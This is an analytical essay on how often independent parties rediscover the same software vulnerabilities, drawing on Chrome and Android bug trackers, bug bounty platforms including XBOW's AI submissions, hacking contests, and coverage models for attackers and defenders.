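Within days, CyberSecPolitics (2017) checked the 468 records against Chrome's public bug tracker and found that most of them weren't rediscoveries. Google runs a fuzzer called ClusterFuzz, which files a report when it makes Chrome crash. One flaw can cause many different crashes, so ClusterFuzz often files several reports of the same flaw, which staff then merge. The researchers had relied on the tracker's "duplicate" label, so they counted these repeat reports as independent discoveries. CyberSecPolitics thought that only the records with an identifier in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 45 of them, were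 genuine rediscoveries, which gave a rate of 1.3 percent.

Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted the error. They restricted the Chrome data to the stable public release, checked the duplicates by hand and got an interim rate of 6 to 9 percent. The final rate of 10.8 percent is higher, perhaps because more records were accessible by then. The Firefox rate was also revised down, from 17.1 to 14 percent.

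The hand-checked figure deserves more weight than the 1.3 percent. The critic's quick filter throws out some real cases, such as a flaw with no CVE number that a CERT researcher and a well-known Chrome bug hunter reported ten days apart in December 2010. The critic's denominator also still included the flaws from test versions.

The revised count has errors in both directions, but it probably misses more duplicates than it wrongly includes. Herr and colleagues rejected apparent duplicates that Google couldn't reproduce or that turned out to concern other software. They also found a flaw that Google had discovered internally without filing a duplicate. A comment mentioned the internal discovery, but the flaw was counted only because a second outsider had also reported it. The researchers don't know how many similar cases left no trace.

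The duplicate counts include flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found, which seems right. Google built ClusterFuzz to find flaws before attackers do, so these matches help show what share of an outsider's flaws Google has also found. Two human researchers reading code probably find the same flaw less often than these counts suggest.

They also withdrew a calculation about the NSA. They had taken an estimate by Columbia University researchers that the agency kept 50 to 250 vulnerabilities, applied their rediscovery rates and assumed that half of the rediscoveries were harmless. With rates of 15 to 20 percent, this comes to between 4 and 25 flaws a year. The abstract had then suggested that rediscovery of the agency's secrets might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. Herr and Schneier later called this "at best, a thought experiment", because nobody outside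 the agencies can describe the flaws they keep.

### Flaws with three or more finders

Among Chrome flaws with at least one duplicate, about 20 percent had two or more. For Firefox and Android, the share was about 30 percent. These figures can be used to test Rescorla's assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find.

If every Chrome flaw had the same chance of attracting duplicate reports, and those reports arrived independently, the number of duplicates per flaw would follow a Poisson distribution. If 10.8 percent of flaws get at least one duplicate, the average would be 0.114 duplicates per flaw (−ln 0.892), and only about 6 percent of the flaws with a duplicate would have a second one. The observed share is more than three times that. The same calculation gives 7 percent for Firefox and 12 percent for Android, but the observed share is about 30 percent for both.

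Repeat finds cluster on certain flaws. Herr and colleagues suggest that these flaws are shallow, which is the natural explanation, though flaws that stayed open longer or that people were discussing would also be found repeatedly. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, an average duplicate rate overstates the chance that someone else will find a hard one.

The repeat finds also let us convert the duplicate rate into something closer to coverage. The 10.8 percent is a share of flaws, but a flaw with three finders is on three searchers' lists. If 156 Chrome flaws had two reports and 39 had three, there were 2,032 reports in all, of which 429 concerned a shared flaw. So there is a 21 percent chance that another party also reported the flaw in a randomly chosen Chrome report. For Android the figure is 39 percent. These rates estimate how much of one reporter's list all the other reporters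 combined also have, at least before the fix.

### How the observation window biases the rate

Duplicate counts depend on how fast a vendor patches, because a patch ends the period in which someone else can report the same flaw. Suppose the chance that somebody new finds and reports a given flaw is 5 percent a month. With equally good bug hunters, a vendor that patches everything after one month will record a duplicate rate of 5 percent. One that takes three months will record 14 percent (1 − 0.95³), and one that takes a year will record 46 percent.

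This probably affects OpenSSL most. Someone close to the project told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may patch within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report. OpenSSL's records also credit only Google's Neel Mehta with Heartbleed and omit Codenomicon's independent discovery. If Heartbleed is among the 57 OpenSSL flaws, counting it as a rediscovery would raise the rate from 3.5 to 5.3 percent.

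For Chrome and Android, the study shows how duplicates build up after the first report:

| Time since first report | Chrome | Android |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| 3 months | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| 1 year | 10.2% | 21.9% |

Both curves rise quickly and then go nearly flat, and more than 60 percent of the first year's duplicates arrive in the first month. Patching would flatten the curves even if people kept finding the unpatched flaws at the same pace, because a patched flaw can't get a duplicate but still counts in the denominator. The vendor patches many of the flaws within a few months, so the flat part of the curves doesn't show that a flaw nobody else has found by then will never be found again.

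Rediscovery probably does slow somewhat, because researchers find the easy flaws first. To separate this slowing from the effect of patches, an analyst would have to count each flaw only while it was unpatched, much as Ablon and Bogart counted each exploit only for as long as they could observe it. That requires the date of every fix. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that a longer patch window could raise a program's rate, but leave the question for further work. A longer window may partly explain why Android's rate is twice Chrome's.

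The duplicate rate for unpatched flaws could be very different from the published one. If Chrome's first-month rate of 6.9 percent continued for a year, 58 percent of the flaws would get a second report (1 − 0.931¹²), compared with the recorded 10.2 percent. If nobody patched anything, the share that others would find in a year is probably between those two figures, but the published data can't narrow the range much.

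### Why "annualized" rates don't compare with RAND's

Herr and colleagues describe their rediscovery rates of 10.8 to 21.9 percent as "annualized" and contrast them with RAND's yearly 5.76 percent, but they did not restate their own rates for a full year of exposure. The 10.8 percent is the share of Chrome flaws from nine years of records that received a second report before the case closed. A flaw that Google fixed after 40 days counts the same as one that stayed open to rediscovery for 300.

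BUSBY's exploits stayed secret, so outsiders could keep finding them year after year. Considering only how long bugs are open to rediscovery, a duplicate rate should be lower than a yearly rediscovery rate for a secret stockpile.

Several other differences push the tracker rate up. Bug trackers list flaws that somebody has reported, so they over-represent flaws that people can find, while BUSBY kept the ones worth exploiting. A duplicate needs only a private report to the vendor, whereas RAND counted a rediscovery only once the flaw was public. The vendor's own staff and fuzzers can make the second find. Trackers also count duplicates regardless of who found the flaw first, while RAND counted only outsiders' rediscoveries of flaws BUSBY held. The errors run in both directions and their size is unknown, so it means little that one rate is about twice the other.

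Herr and colleagues emphasize the comparison over 90 days, when the duplicate rate was 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android, against less than 1 percent for RAND. But the RAND figure is a median that is unreliable over short intervals. The vulnerability lifetimes in RAND's study imply a rate of about 3.5 percent, which would make Chrome's rate less than three times RAND's instead of eleven times. Differences in the kinds of flaw could easily explain the remaining gap.

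A vendor can use the tracker rates more directly. If it keeps a serious browser flaw under embargo for three months, it should expect at least a one in ten chance that somebody else will report it in that time. The recorded rate is a minimum because it leaves out people who would have reported a flaw if Google hadn't fixed it first, and people who found a flaw but didn't report it.

### Are the finders independent?

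A second report doesn't imply that a flaw is easy to find unless the second finder worked independently. CERT/CC, which often handles such reports, warns that researchers talk to one another and hunt in the same places. Even a casual remark that a product looks interesting can lead others to examine it. A finder may also share a report with friends so that each can submit it for a share of a larger bounty.

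Publicity may account for many of the Android duplicates. The data begin in July 2015, the month the security firm Zimperium announced Stagefright, a set of flaws that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Several of the duplicates are in the same media library as those flaws. People who had read about Stagefright knew where to look, and some of them found the same bugs as one another. Those finds are independent in the sense that nobody copied a report, but a rate from those 17 months will be too high for code that nobody is talking about. Herr and colleagues say they can't tell how many of their rediscoveries are truly independent.

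Shared attention might matter more or less for attackers. An attacker reads the same announcements and may rush to the same code. He may also avoid popular code because so many people are looking at it that a patch is likely to ruin his exploit.

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi and colleagues (2023) revisited these questions for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find. They argued that the value of a bounty report depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the vendor's own experts could find and patch it. This is Rescorla's *p*, limited to the time before the vendor could patch the flaw itself. Unlike Rescorla, they concluded that finding and patching flaws has clear benefits, because it makes flaws harder for attackers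 to find.

Atefi and colleagues also compared the types of flaw that outside hunters reported, that the vendors' own teams found, and that attackers exploited. All three differed significantly. This is a reason for vendors to run bounties, since outsiders find flaws that staff miss. But it also makes duplicate rates a less reliable estimate of how many of attackers' flaws defenders also find. Most duplicates are matches between outside hunters, or between a hunter and the vendor. If attackers concentrate on other types of flaw, defenders' finds will overlap less with attackers' finds than with each other's. Atefi and colleagues recommend that vendors give hunters stronger incentives to look for the types that attackers use.

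## Reading duplicate rates from bug bounties and hacking contests

Many companies hire a bounty platform, such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, to recruit outside bug hunters and check their reports. These platforms cover a much wider range of software than the tracker studies, including websites and mobile apps. Their duplicate rates are often higher than those in the tracker studies, partly because the platforms and the studies count different things.

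### What happens to a second report

*Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025), a study of more than 480,000 Bugcrowd submissions from 2012 to mid-2021, describes how staff at the platform or the company sort every report. They reject reports that are invalid or outside the program's scope and class the rest as unique or duplicate. Only the first report of a flaw that the company didn't already know about qualifies for a reward. In paid programs, later reporters normally get only points, which improve their chances of an invitation to private programs, where companies choose who may take part.

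A report can be a duplicate because another hunter reported the flaw earlier or because the company's own staff had already found it. Matches with the company's own finds are better evidence of defender coverage, but the published figures don't separate the two kinds of duplicate. A company that leaves a known flaw unfixed for a year will also keep marking new reports of it as duplicates.

These records undercount independent rediscoveries in some ways and overcount them in others. People at companies such as Cisco and Apple told Herr and colleagues that internal fixes might go unrecorded, which would make an outsider's report of the same flaw look unique. Hunters also have little reason to write up an obvious flaw if they suspect others have already reported it. Overcounting can happen because some hunters submit the same flaw repeatedly under several aliases, and because a company saves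 a bounty when its reviewers decide that two similar reports describe one flaw.

### Counting reports instead of flaws

Studies of trackers mostly measure the share of flaws that had more than one finder. Bounty platforms process and pay for reports, so their figures often give the share of reports that were duplicates. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) uses Bugcrowd's records for March to May of five years to count the valid reports that earned money. It classes every valid report as either paid or duplicate, so the unpaid share is the duplicate share.

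| Spring of | Paid share of valid reports | Implied duplicate share | Duplicates per first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 and 2018 | 48–49% | 51–52% | about 1.1 |
| 2019 and 2021 | 36–37% | 63–64% | about 1.7 |
| 2020 | 16% | 84% | about 5 |

These shares are probably a little high, because the data include points-only programs, where even a first report earns no money. They are still far above the equivalent 15 percent for Chromium, where Atefi and colleagues counted 3,905 duplicates among 25,358 valid reports.

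The share of reports that are duplicates can't be converted into the share of flaws found more than once without knowing how the duplicates are spread across flaws. Suppose a program receives 100 valid reports, of which 48 are first reports and 52 are duplicates. The share of flaws with more than one finder could be anywhere from 2 percent, if all 52 duplicates concern one obvious flaw, to 100 percent, if they cover all 48 flaws. The 52 percent therefore can't be compared directly with Chrome's 10.8 percent, which measures a different quantity.

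The 2020 figure shows how much a bounty platform's duplicate share depends on the number of people searching each program. When Covid-19 cost people their jobs or put them on leave, many started hunting for bugs on Bugcrowd, while the number of programs grew only slightly. The chance of being paid for a valid report fell from more than one in three to about one in six, then recovered the next year. The flaws hadn't become easier to find, though some of the rise in duplicates may reflect inexperienced newcomers reporting the same easy flaws.

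### XBOW's duplicates

XBOW's AI system topped HackerOne's rankings in 2025. *The Road to Top 1*, published by XBOW, gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports that the system produced and the company's security team reviewed before submission. Program owners had resolved 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as valid. They marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as informative, meaning they acknowledged the report but did not pay for it. Another 36 were not applicable, and 158 were still new or pending.

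| Reports included | Number | Duplicate share |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | about 1,060 | 20% |
| Excluding informative and not applicable | about 815 | 26% |
| Only those judged valid (resolved, accepted or duplicate) | 641 | 32% |

The 32 percent is the most useful of these, because the other two denominators include reports that were invalid, of little value or still undecided. It is also closer to defender coverage than most bounty figures, because another hunter or the company already knew about all 208 duplicates when XBOW reported them. If XBOW had been an attacker and everyone else the defender, the defender would already have known about a third of XBOW's valid finds. Including flaws that others found after XBOW reported them would raise the share, but they aren't in XBOW's count.

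The 32 percent duplicate share comes from one system, XBOW, which chose targets by scoring them for the best return on its effort. It also grouped near-identical copies of websites, such as test versions, because a flaw in one copy is likely to exist in the others. Without that grouping, its duplicate share might have been higher. Most of the flaws it reported in the last 90 days were of medium severity (524, against 54 critical and 242 high), so the 32 percent is weak evidence about duplicate rates for the most dangerous flaws.

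Waisman (2025) says in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company stopped pursuing the rankings after reaching first place worldwide. Its duplicates therefore date from when it was competing for rank. A defender or attacker using the same system for another purpose might search differently.

### Severity and difficulty

Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues duplicate rates by severity, on a five-tier scale. The rate was 16.9 percent for the most severe flaws, 28.1 percent for the second tier and 25.8 percent for the third. The data cover public and private programs. Herr and colleagues don't say whether the rates are percentages of flaws or of reports.

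Less severe flaws may have higher duplicate rates because they are easier to find, though the third tier's rate is slightly below the second's. Companies also tend to fix the worst flaws first, which leaves less time for a second report. Suppose each rate is the share of flaws reported more than once, and a typical top-tier flaw stays open for one month. If second-tier flaws were no easier to find but stayed open for 1.8 months, their rate would be 1 − 0.831^1.8, or 28 percent, so a modest difference in repair time could produce the whole gap.

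All three rates are also well below the duplicate share of about half that the payment data imply for 2017 and 2018. The gap may exist because Bugcrowd counted flaws instead of reports, or included rejected reports in the denominator. The figures also leave out the two lowest tiers, which may attract many more duplicates. Without published definitions, the figures are better evidence that severe flaws have fewer recorded duplicates than they are evidence of how often any flaw is found twice.

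### A simulated rate for young and hardened software

Two other figures cited in this debate, 9 percent and 0.8 percent, come from a simulation. *The Wolves of Vuln Street* (Siegel and Moussouris, 2017), a talk for the 2015 RSA security conference, models the market for zero-days. In the model, an attacker stockpiles the flaws it finds, while defenders patch the ones they find. Both sides gain skill through learning and recruitment and lose it as people leave. Defenders can also find flaws already in the attacker's stockpile, at a rate that depends on how closely the two sides' searches match. With the parameters Siegel and Moussouris chose, the overlap was 9 percent for young software and 0.8 percent for hardened software.

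The mechanism is reasonable. Both sides find the easy flaws in young software, and once those are patched, each side finds a few of the hard ones roughly at random. But the percentages depend on the chosen parameters, and Herr and colleagues noted in 2017 that no formal paper had described the method and data. Chrome is heavily tested, yet 10.8 percent of its serious flaws had duplicates, more than the model gives even for young software. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chrome's tracker counts finds by many searchers, but 0.8 percent would be a poor default for any well-tested program.

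The model was meant to show which policies would shrink the attacker's stockpile. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, an article about the same work, reports that paying for more individual flaws helps most in young software. In mature software, improving defenders' tools works better because it helps them find more of the flaws that attackers already hold. The article also reports that many hackers who sell to governments say they find most of their flaws without tools. If so, better fuzzers for defenders might mainly uncover flaws that these hackers don't have.

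### How rewards spread hunters out

Only the first report of a bug earns the bounty, so hunters have a reason to look where others haven't. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public HackerOne programs in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a program's launch, then declined in proportion to time raised to the power −0.4. On that curve, the weekly rate is about 40 percent of the first week's rate after ten weeks and about 20 percent after a year.

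Rewards for later flaws were higher, but not by enough to keep hunters in one program. On the fitted curves, a hunter's expected payoff for the tenth flaw in the same program was about a third of the payoff for the first. For a hunter who moved between programs, the tenth payoff was about one and a half times the first. Hunters moved accordingly, and in the simplest version of the statistical model, each new program that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program.

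Maillart and colleagues counted rewarded reports and not duplicates, so any effect on overlap is an inference. When hunters leave an old program, second reports of the same flaw become less likely there, and hunters who join a new program early have fewer earlier reports to duplicate. However, if many hunters join in the same week, they may well find the same easy flaws. Private programs limit that crowding by restricting who can join, and Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer found that reports to these programs were less likely to be duplicates.

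Maillart and colleagues also found that programs with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws. If hunters mostly found the same flaws, doubling their number should yield much less than double the flaws. But programs with more software to examine probably also attract more hunters, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of adding hunters to one program. The surge in duplicates in 2020 is better evidence of that effect because it followed a sudden rise in the number of hunters.

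Larger rewards can draw researchers back to the same targets. In July 2024 Google raised some of its bounties by up to 200 percent. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) reports that Google then received more high-value flaws, both from veterans who had shifted their attention and from top researchers new to the program. Having more skilled people search for the same class of flaw should produce more overlap, but the study measured the number of valuable reports, not how often they overlapped.

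Bounty hunters try to avoid one another because whoever reports a flaw second gets nothing. Attackers have less reason to avoid crowded targets, since they can keep using a flaw that another attacker also has, at least until the vendor fixes it. The overlap among hunters may therefore understate the overlap between an attacker and a defender searching the same program.

Platform rules also change who takes part. Since 2023, platforms have responded to floods of poor AI-generated reports with rules such as submission caps, deposits and required working demonstrations. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out that attackers don't use the platforms and so aren't bound by these rules. In their economic model, the rules drive away some skilled hunters, and defenders find fewer of the severe flaws before attackers do. Duplicates would probably also fall because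 fewer people would be reporting. A lower duplicate rate in 2026 than in 2021 could therefore mean that defenders find less of what attackers find, even if the flaws are no harder to find.

### What contests add

Hacking contests hold more of these conditions fixed. At Pwn2Own, the best known, the Zero Day Initiative announces the targets in advance, and teams demonstrate exploits against up-to-date versions. The organisers report the flaws to the vendors. If an entry relies on a flaw that the vendor already knew about or that an earlier team has just used, the organisers record a collision and usually pay less. Skilled teams therefore attack the same hardened products by the same date, with a strong reason to keep their flaws secret until then.

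A collision with the vendor is a fairly direct measure of defender coverage, because the vendor already knew about a flaw that a capable attacker was relying on. Collisions between teams measure something different and can happen only when several teams attack the same product. If two teams bring the same flaw, the organisers record one collision, against whichever team goes second. An analyst should therefore count the two kinds separately and, for collisions between teams, leave out products with only one entry.

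The duplicate rate also depends on whether flaws or entries are counted, because many entries chain several flaws together. Suppose 20 entries use 40 different flaws, two each, and the vendor already knew one of the flaws in six entries. The vendor knew 6 of the 40 flaws, or 15 percent, but fixing those six would have broken 6 of the 20 exploits, or 30 percent. The 30 percent figure better estimates the share of working exploits an attacker would lose once the vendor shipped its fixes.

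Contest results also leave out exploits that are never demonstrated. If teams had withdrawn five other entries because vendors patched a flaw in each shortly before the event, vendors would have broken or been able to break 11 of 25 prepared exploits, or 44 percent. A single contest is also a small sample. With 6 collisions in 20 entries, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 12 to 54 percent. Pooling several years would narrow it, but the products, prizes and teams change from one contest to the next.

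## Calculating how overlap changes with effort, difficulty and skill

Duplicate rates from trackers, bounties and contests describe particular people searching particular software for a limited time. Estimating how overlap would change with a stronger attacker or a more persistent defender requires a model of the search. A simple model assigns each vulnerability two detection probabilities, *a* for the attacker and *d* for the defender. Each is the chance that the searcher finds that vulnerability with a given amount of effort.

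### The coverage formula

Assume that the two sides work separately, so that whether the attacker finds a particular flaw makes no difference to the defender's chance of finding it. The chance that both find it is then *a* × *d*. Adding up *a* over all the flaws in the program gives the number the attacker should expect to find, and adding up *a* × *d* gives the number both sides should expect to have. Expected defender coverage is the ratio of the two:

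coverage = sum(*a* × *d*) / sum(*a*).

This is an average of the defender's detection probabilities, weighted by the attacker's chance of finding each flaw. A flaw that the attacker cannot find has zero weight, even if the defender finds it easily.

An equivalent form separates the defender's general ability from the match between the two searches. The covariance of *a* and *d* is the mean of *a* × *d* minus the product of the two means. It is positive if the flaws that are easier than average for one side tend to be easier for the other. Substituting it into the ratio gives

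coverage = mean(*d*) + cov(*a*, *d*) / mean(*a*).

Suppose a program has two flaws, and the defender has a 90 percent chance of finding the first and a 10 percent chance of finding the second. If the attacker has the same chances, the defender can be expected to find 82 percent of what the attacker finds (0.81 + 0.01, divided by 1). If both have a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw, the figure is 50 percent. If the defender's chances are 90 and 10 percent but the attacker's are 10 and 90 percent, it is 18 percent. In all three cases, the attacker and defender each find one flaw on average.

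If all flaws are equally hard for the defender to find, the covariance is zero and coverage equals the fraction of flaws the defender finds. A defender who finds 20 percent of all flaws covers 20 percent of any attacker's list, however long it is. The attacker's strength affects coverage only because some flaws are harder to find than others.

The formula assumes that the two sides work separately, but it can still account for publicity that influences both. An analyst can represent an event such as the Stagefright announcement by raising both sides' probabilities of finding vulnerabilities in the publicized code. If information leaks from one side to the other, the assumption fails and the formula underestimates the overlap.

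### Programs that fail together

Software engineers worked out the same mathematics in the 1980s for a different problem. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each answer. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, they should both fail on one input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates imply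 that two or more would fail on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more versions. For example, several students checking whether three points lie on a straight line tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They also suggested testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The result was controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused some proponents of N-version programming of misdescribing their work.

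*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown why uneven difficulty would have this effect. If a certain share of programmers would write a version that fails on a given input, two programmers chosen at random who never communicate will both fail on it with a probability equal to that share squared. Across all inputs, the average of the squared shares exceeds the square of the average share by the variance of the share, so the versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. The coverage formula has the same structure for two equally skilled searchers who search in the same way, with the variance of *d* in place of the covariance.

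*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. The extended model has a covariance where the original had a variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied the model to finding faults, using data from an earlier experiment. Students examined two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight faults that the experimenters had planted. In the final data, 27 students had checked the code and 36 had tested the running program. The study lists the share of each group that missed each fault, which is enough to calculate coverage. With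 a checker as the attacker, the results are:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all faults that an average tester finds | 53% | 51% |
| Coverage of a checker's finds by a tester | 53% | 44% |
| Coverage of a checker's finds by another checker | 70% | 67% |

The average checker found 59 percent of the faults in Program 1 and 56 percent in Program 2, so checkers were only slightly better than testers. Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from the method. In Program 2, 94 percent of testers missed a fault that only 15 percent of checkers missed.

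Suppose a defender has had one tester search Program 2, and the attacker is a checker. Adding a second tester would raise the defender's coverage of the attacker's finds from 44 to 58 percent, while adding a checker would raise it to 84 percent. Copying the attacker's method is therefore a good way to cover its finds, if the defender knows the method. A mixture is better for finding as many faults as possible, since one checker and one tester would miss 18 percent of the faults in Program 2, while two checkers would miss 25 percent.

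The participants were students looking for eight faults in each program, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry over to other settings. The study is still useful because it measured detection probabilities directly, which almost no study of real vulnerabilities does. It also found a negative covariance in one program and a slightly positive one in the other, so defenders cannot assume that coverage will exceed the fraction of flaws they find.

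The covariance is probably positive for AI models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers with the same training, language and reference materials tend to make the same misinterpretations. Language models learn from much of the same text and code, so the same flaws are likely to be easy for many of them to find.

### One human rate, several AI results

The following example uses invented numbers. A program has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy to find, 300 are medium and 600 are deep. Two equally skilled human teams and three AI systems of different strength search it.

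| Class | Flaws | Each human team | Strong AI | Weaker AI | Much weaker AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 300 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Deep | 600 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Expected finds | | 22.2 | 519 | 227 | 56 |

Each human team finds on average 15 easy flaws, 6 medium ones and 1.2 deep ones, or 22.2 in all. The two teams share on average 100 × 0.15² = 2.25 easy flaws, 0.12 medium ones and almost no deep ones. These 2.37 shared flaws are 10.7 percent of each team's total, an overlap similar to Chrome's duplicate rate. If all the flaws had been equally hard, the overlap would have been 2.2 percent, the fraction of all flaws that each team finds.

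Now let the strong AI attack the same code, with each of the others as the defender in turn.

| Defender | Defender's finds | Shared with the strong AI | Coverage of the strong AI's finds | Share of the defender's finds that the strong AI also has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 227 | 194 | 37% | 85% |
| Much weaker AI | 56 | 54 | 10% | 97% |
| One human team | 22 | 20 | 4% | 90% |

The same human rate of 10.7 percent is compatible with AI coverage of 37 percent or 10 percent, depending on the defender. The much weaker AI's coverage is about the same as the human rate only by coincidence. The AI finds only 56 flaws, so it can cover at most 56 of 519, or 10.8 percent. The human rate is low because each team finds only 15 percent of even the easy flaws.

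The human rate also contains almost no information about the medium and deep flaws, because easy flaws account for 95 percent of the expected overlap between the human teams. The rate would be nearly the same if the medium and deep flaws were far easier or harder for an AI than they are in the table.

The strong AI's uncovered flaws are mostly the ones the weaker AI finds difficult:

| Class | Strong AI finds | Weaker AI also has | Uncovered | Coverage |
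|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 | 94 | 5 | 95% |
| Medium | 240 | 96 | 144 | 40% |
| Deep | 180 | 4 | 176 | 2% |
| Total | 519 | 194 | 325 | 37% |

Deep flaws make up 35 percent of what the strong AI finds but 54 percent of what it has left after the vendor patches everything the weaker AI reported. A deep flaw is hard to find but may be harmless. Still, if the attacker needs only one good flaw, 176 deep ones that the defender almost never finds are a serious problem, and a 95 percent success rate on easy flaws does little to help. LWN (2026) quotes a statement about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model with a similar argument about human attackers and automated defenders. If humans can find bugs that machines can't, an attacker can spend months of expert work on finding a single one, so closing that gap helps the defender.

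### What the class averages hide

If the weaker AI's detection probability for medium flaws is 0.4, it might have a 40 percent chance of finding each one, or it might always find the same 120 of the 300 and never find the other 180. It finds 120 on average either way, but its overlap with the attacker may differ.

The 37 percent figure assumes that within each class the two AIs' finds are unrelated. Without that assumption, the class averages alone put coverage between 30 and 44 percent. Coverage is 44 percent (227/519) if the strong AI finds everything the weaker one does. It is 30 percent if their finds overlap as little as possible, because each AI finds so many flaws that they must share at least 94 easy ones and 60 medium ones. For the two human teams, the same calculation gives a range from 0 to 100 percent, since each team finds so few flaws that their lists could be identical or have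 nothing in common.

To test how much accuracy is lost by grouping faults, Littlewood and colleagues split their 16 faults into two classes by the kind of railway code involved, then recalculated the share that two searches would leave undetected. For one checker and one tester, the classes gave 18.8 percent, close to the 18.9 percent from individual faults. For two checkers, the classes gave 20.7 percent, compared with 24.4 percent from individual faults. Classes are therefore a reasonable shortcut when the two sides search differently, but they can underestimate overlap when both sides use the same method. Estimating overlap between an attacker and a defender who run the same AI model requires data on individual flaws.

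### More effort and more skill

If a searcher repeats the same search *n* times, and each attempt has a fresh chance *p* of finding a flaw, the chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A human team with a 2 percent chance of finding a medium flaw has an 18 percent chance after ten times the effort and an 87 percent chance after a hundred times. Its chance for a deep flaw rises from 0.2 percent to 2 percent and then to 18 percent. Applying this to the human teams in the example gives the following coverage:

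| Attacker's effort (expected finds) | Defender's effort 1× | 10× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (22) | 10.7% | 59% | 92% |
| 10× (147) | 9.0% | 51% | 88% |
| 100× (469) | 4.4% | 28% | 74% |

Along the diagonal, where both sides make equal efforts, overlap rises from 11 to 51 to 74 percent as effort increases, with skill and software unchanged. The rate from a light search therefore can't predict overlap after a heavy one. The defender's effort matters more than the attacker's. Raising only the attacker's effort a hundredfold cuts coverage from 10.7 to 4.4 percent, while raising only the defender's by the same factor increases it to 92 percent. The attacker finds the easy flaws first and has to search deeper to find ones the defender has missed.

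Assuming that each attempt has a fresh chance of finding a flaw is optimistic for a single AI model. If the model misses a flaw because it doesn't understand that kind of code, a hundred more runs won't help. In the example, a hundred runs would raise the much weaker AI's coverage of the strong AI's finds from 10 to 59 percent, but no number of runs would take it past 65 percent because it has no chance of finding deep flaws.

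The best data on effort come from fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. They simulated extra machines by compressing the time stamps, so that two machines do six hours' work in three, and assumed no coordination overhead. By that method, 512 machines need less than a minute to find the flaws that one machine found in just under six hours. Finding more flaws in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines for each additional flaw.

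This follows from the formula for repeated attempts. Each flaw has its own chance of turning up on a random input, and some chances are thousands of times smaller than others. As the number of inputs grows, each flaw goes fairly quickly from almost certainly missed to almost certainly found. If the flaws make this change at evenly spaced doublings of effort, every doubling adds about the same number of new flaws. Böhme and Falk stress that this depends on the flaws roughly following a power law, with a few very common ones and many very rare ones. It would not hold if all flaws were equally likely to turn up.

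If two parties run the same fuzzer, the longer list of flaws should therefore contain almost everything on the shorter one. Suppose the defender has found 100 flaws, and each doubling of effort adds five. An attacker with a thousand times as many machines, or about ten doublings, finds 150, so the defender's list still covers 67 percent of the attacker's. To find the other 50, the defender would also need a thousand times as many machines.

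Böhme and Falk give an example with Google as the defender. Its fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs, so Google uses 100 times as many machines for a month and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker with 100 times as many machines as Google used that month would find at most five more. They put the chance that an attacker with only twice as many would find another at about 15 percent or less. Their law seems to imply a higher chance. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so five flaws works out to about 0.75 per doubling, while 15 percent is the fraction of the five that falls in one doubling.

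Better methods change the detection probabilities. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners Böhme and Falk consulted, objected that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed. A fuzzer that knows the grammar of a program's input covers more of the code with a fraction of the computing power. Better methods have also helped language models find more bugs. According to WeLiveSecurity (2026), a team at Arizona State University found around 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with earlier GPT models, about 600 after improving the workflow around the models, and about 1,000 after also training them on known vulnerabilities. An overlap estimate for a named model is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the workflow, training and budget.

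### Estimating the number of flaws from the overlap

The formula also works in reverse. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column on borrowing this method for security, uses frogs as its example. Someone catches and bands 41 frogs, then catches 62, of which six have bands. The banded share of the second catch (6/62) should match the banded share of all the frogs in the pond (41/*N*), so the pond holds about 41 × 62/6 = 424 frogs. A correction for small samples lowers this to 377.

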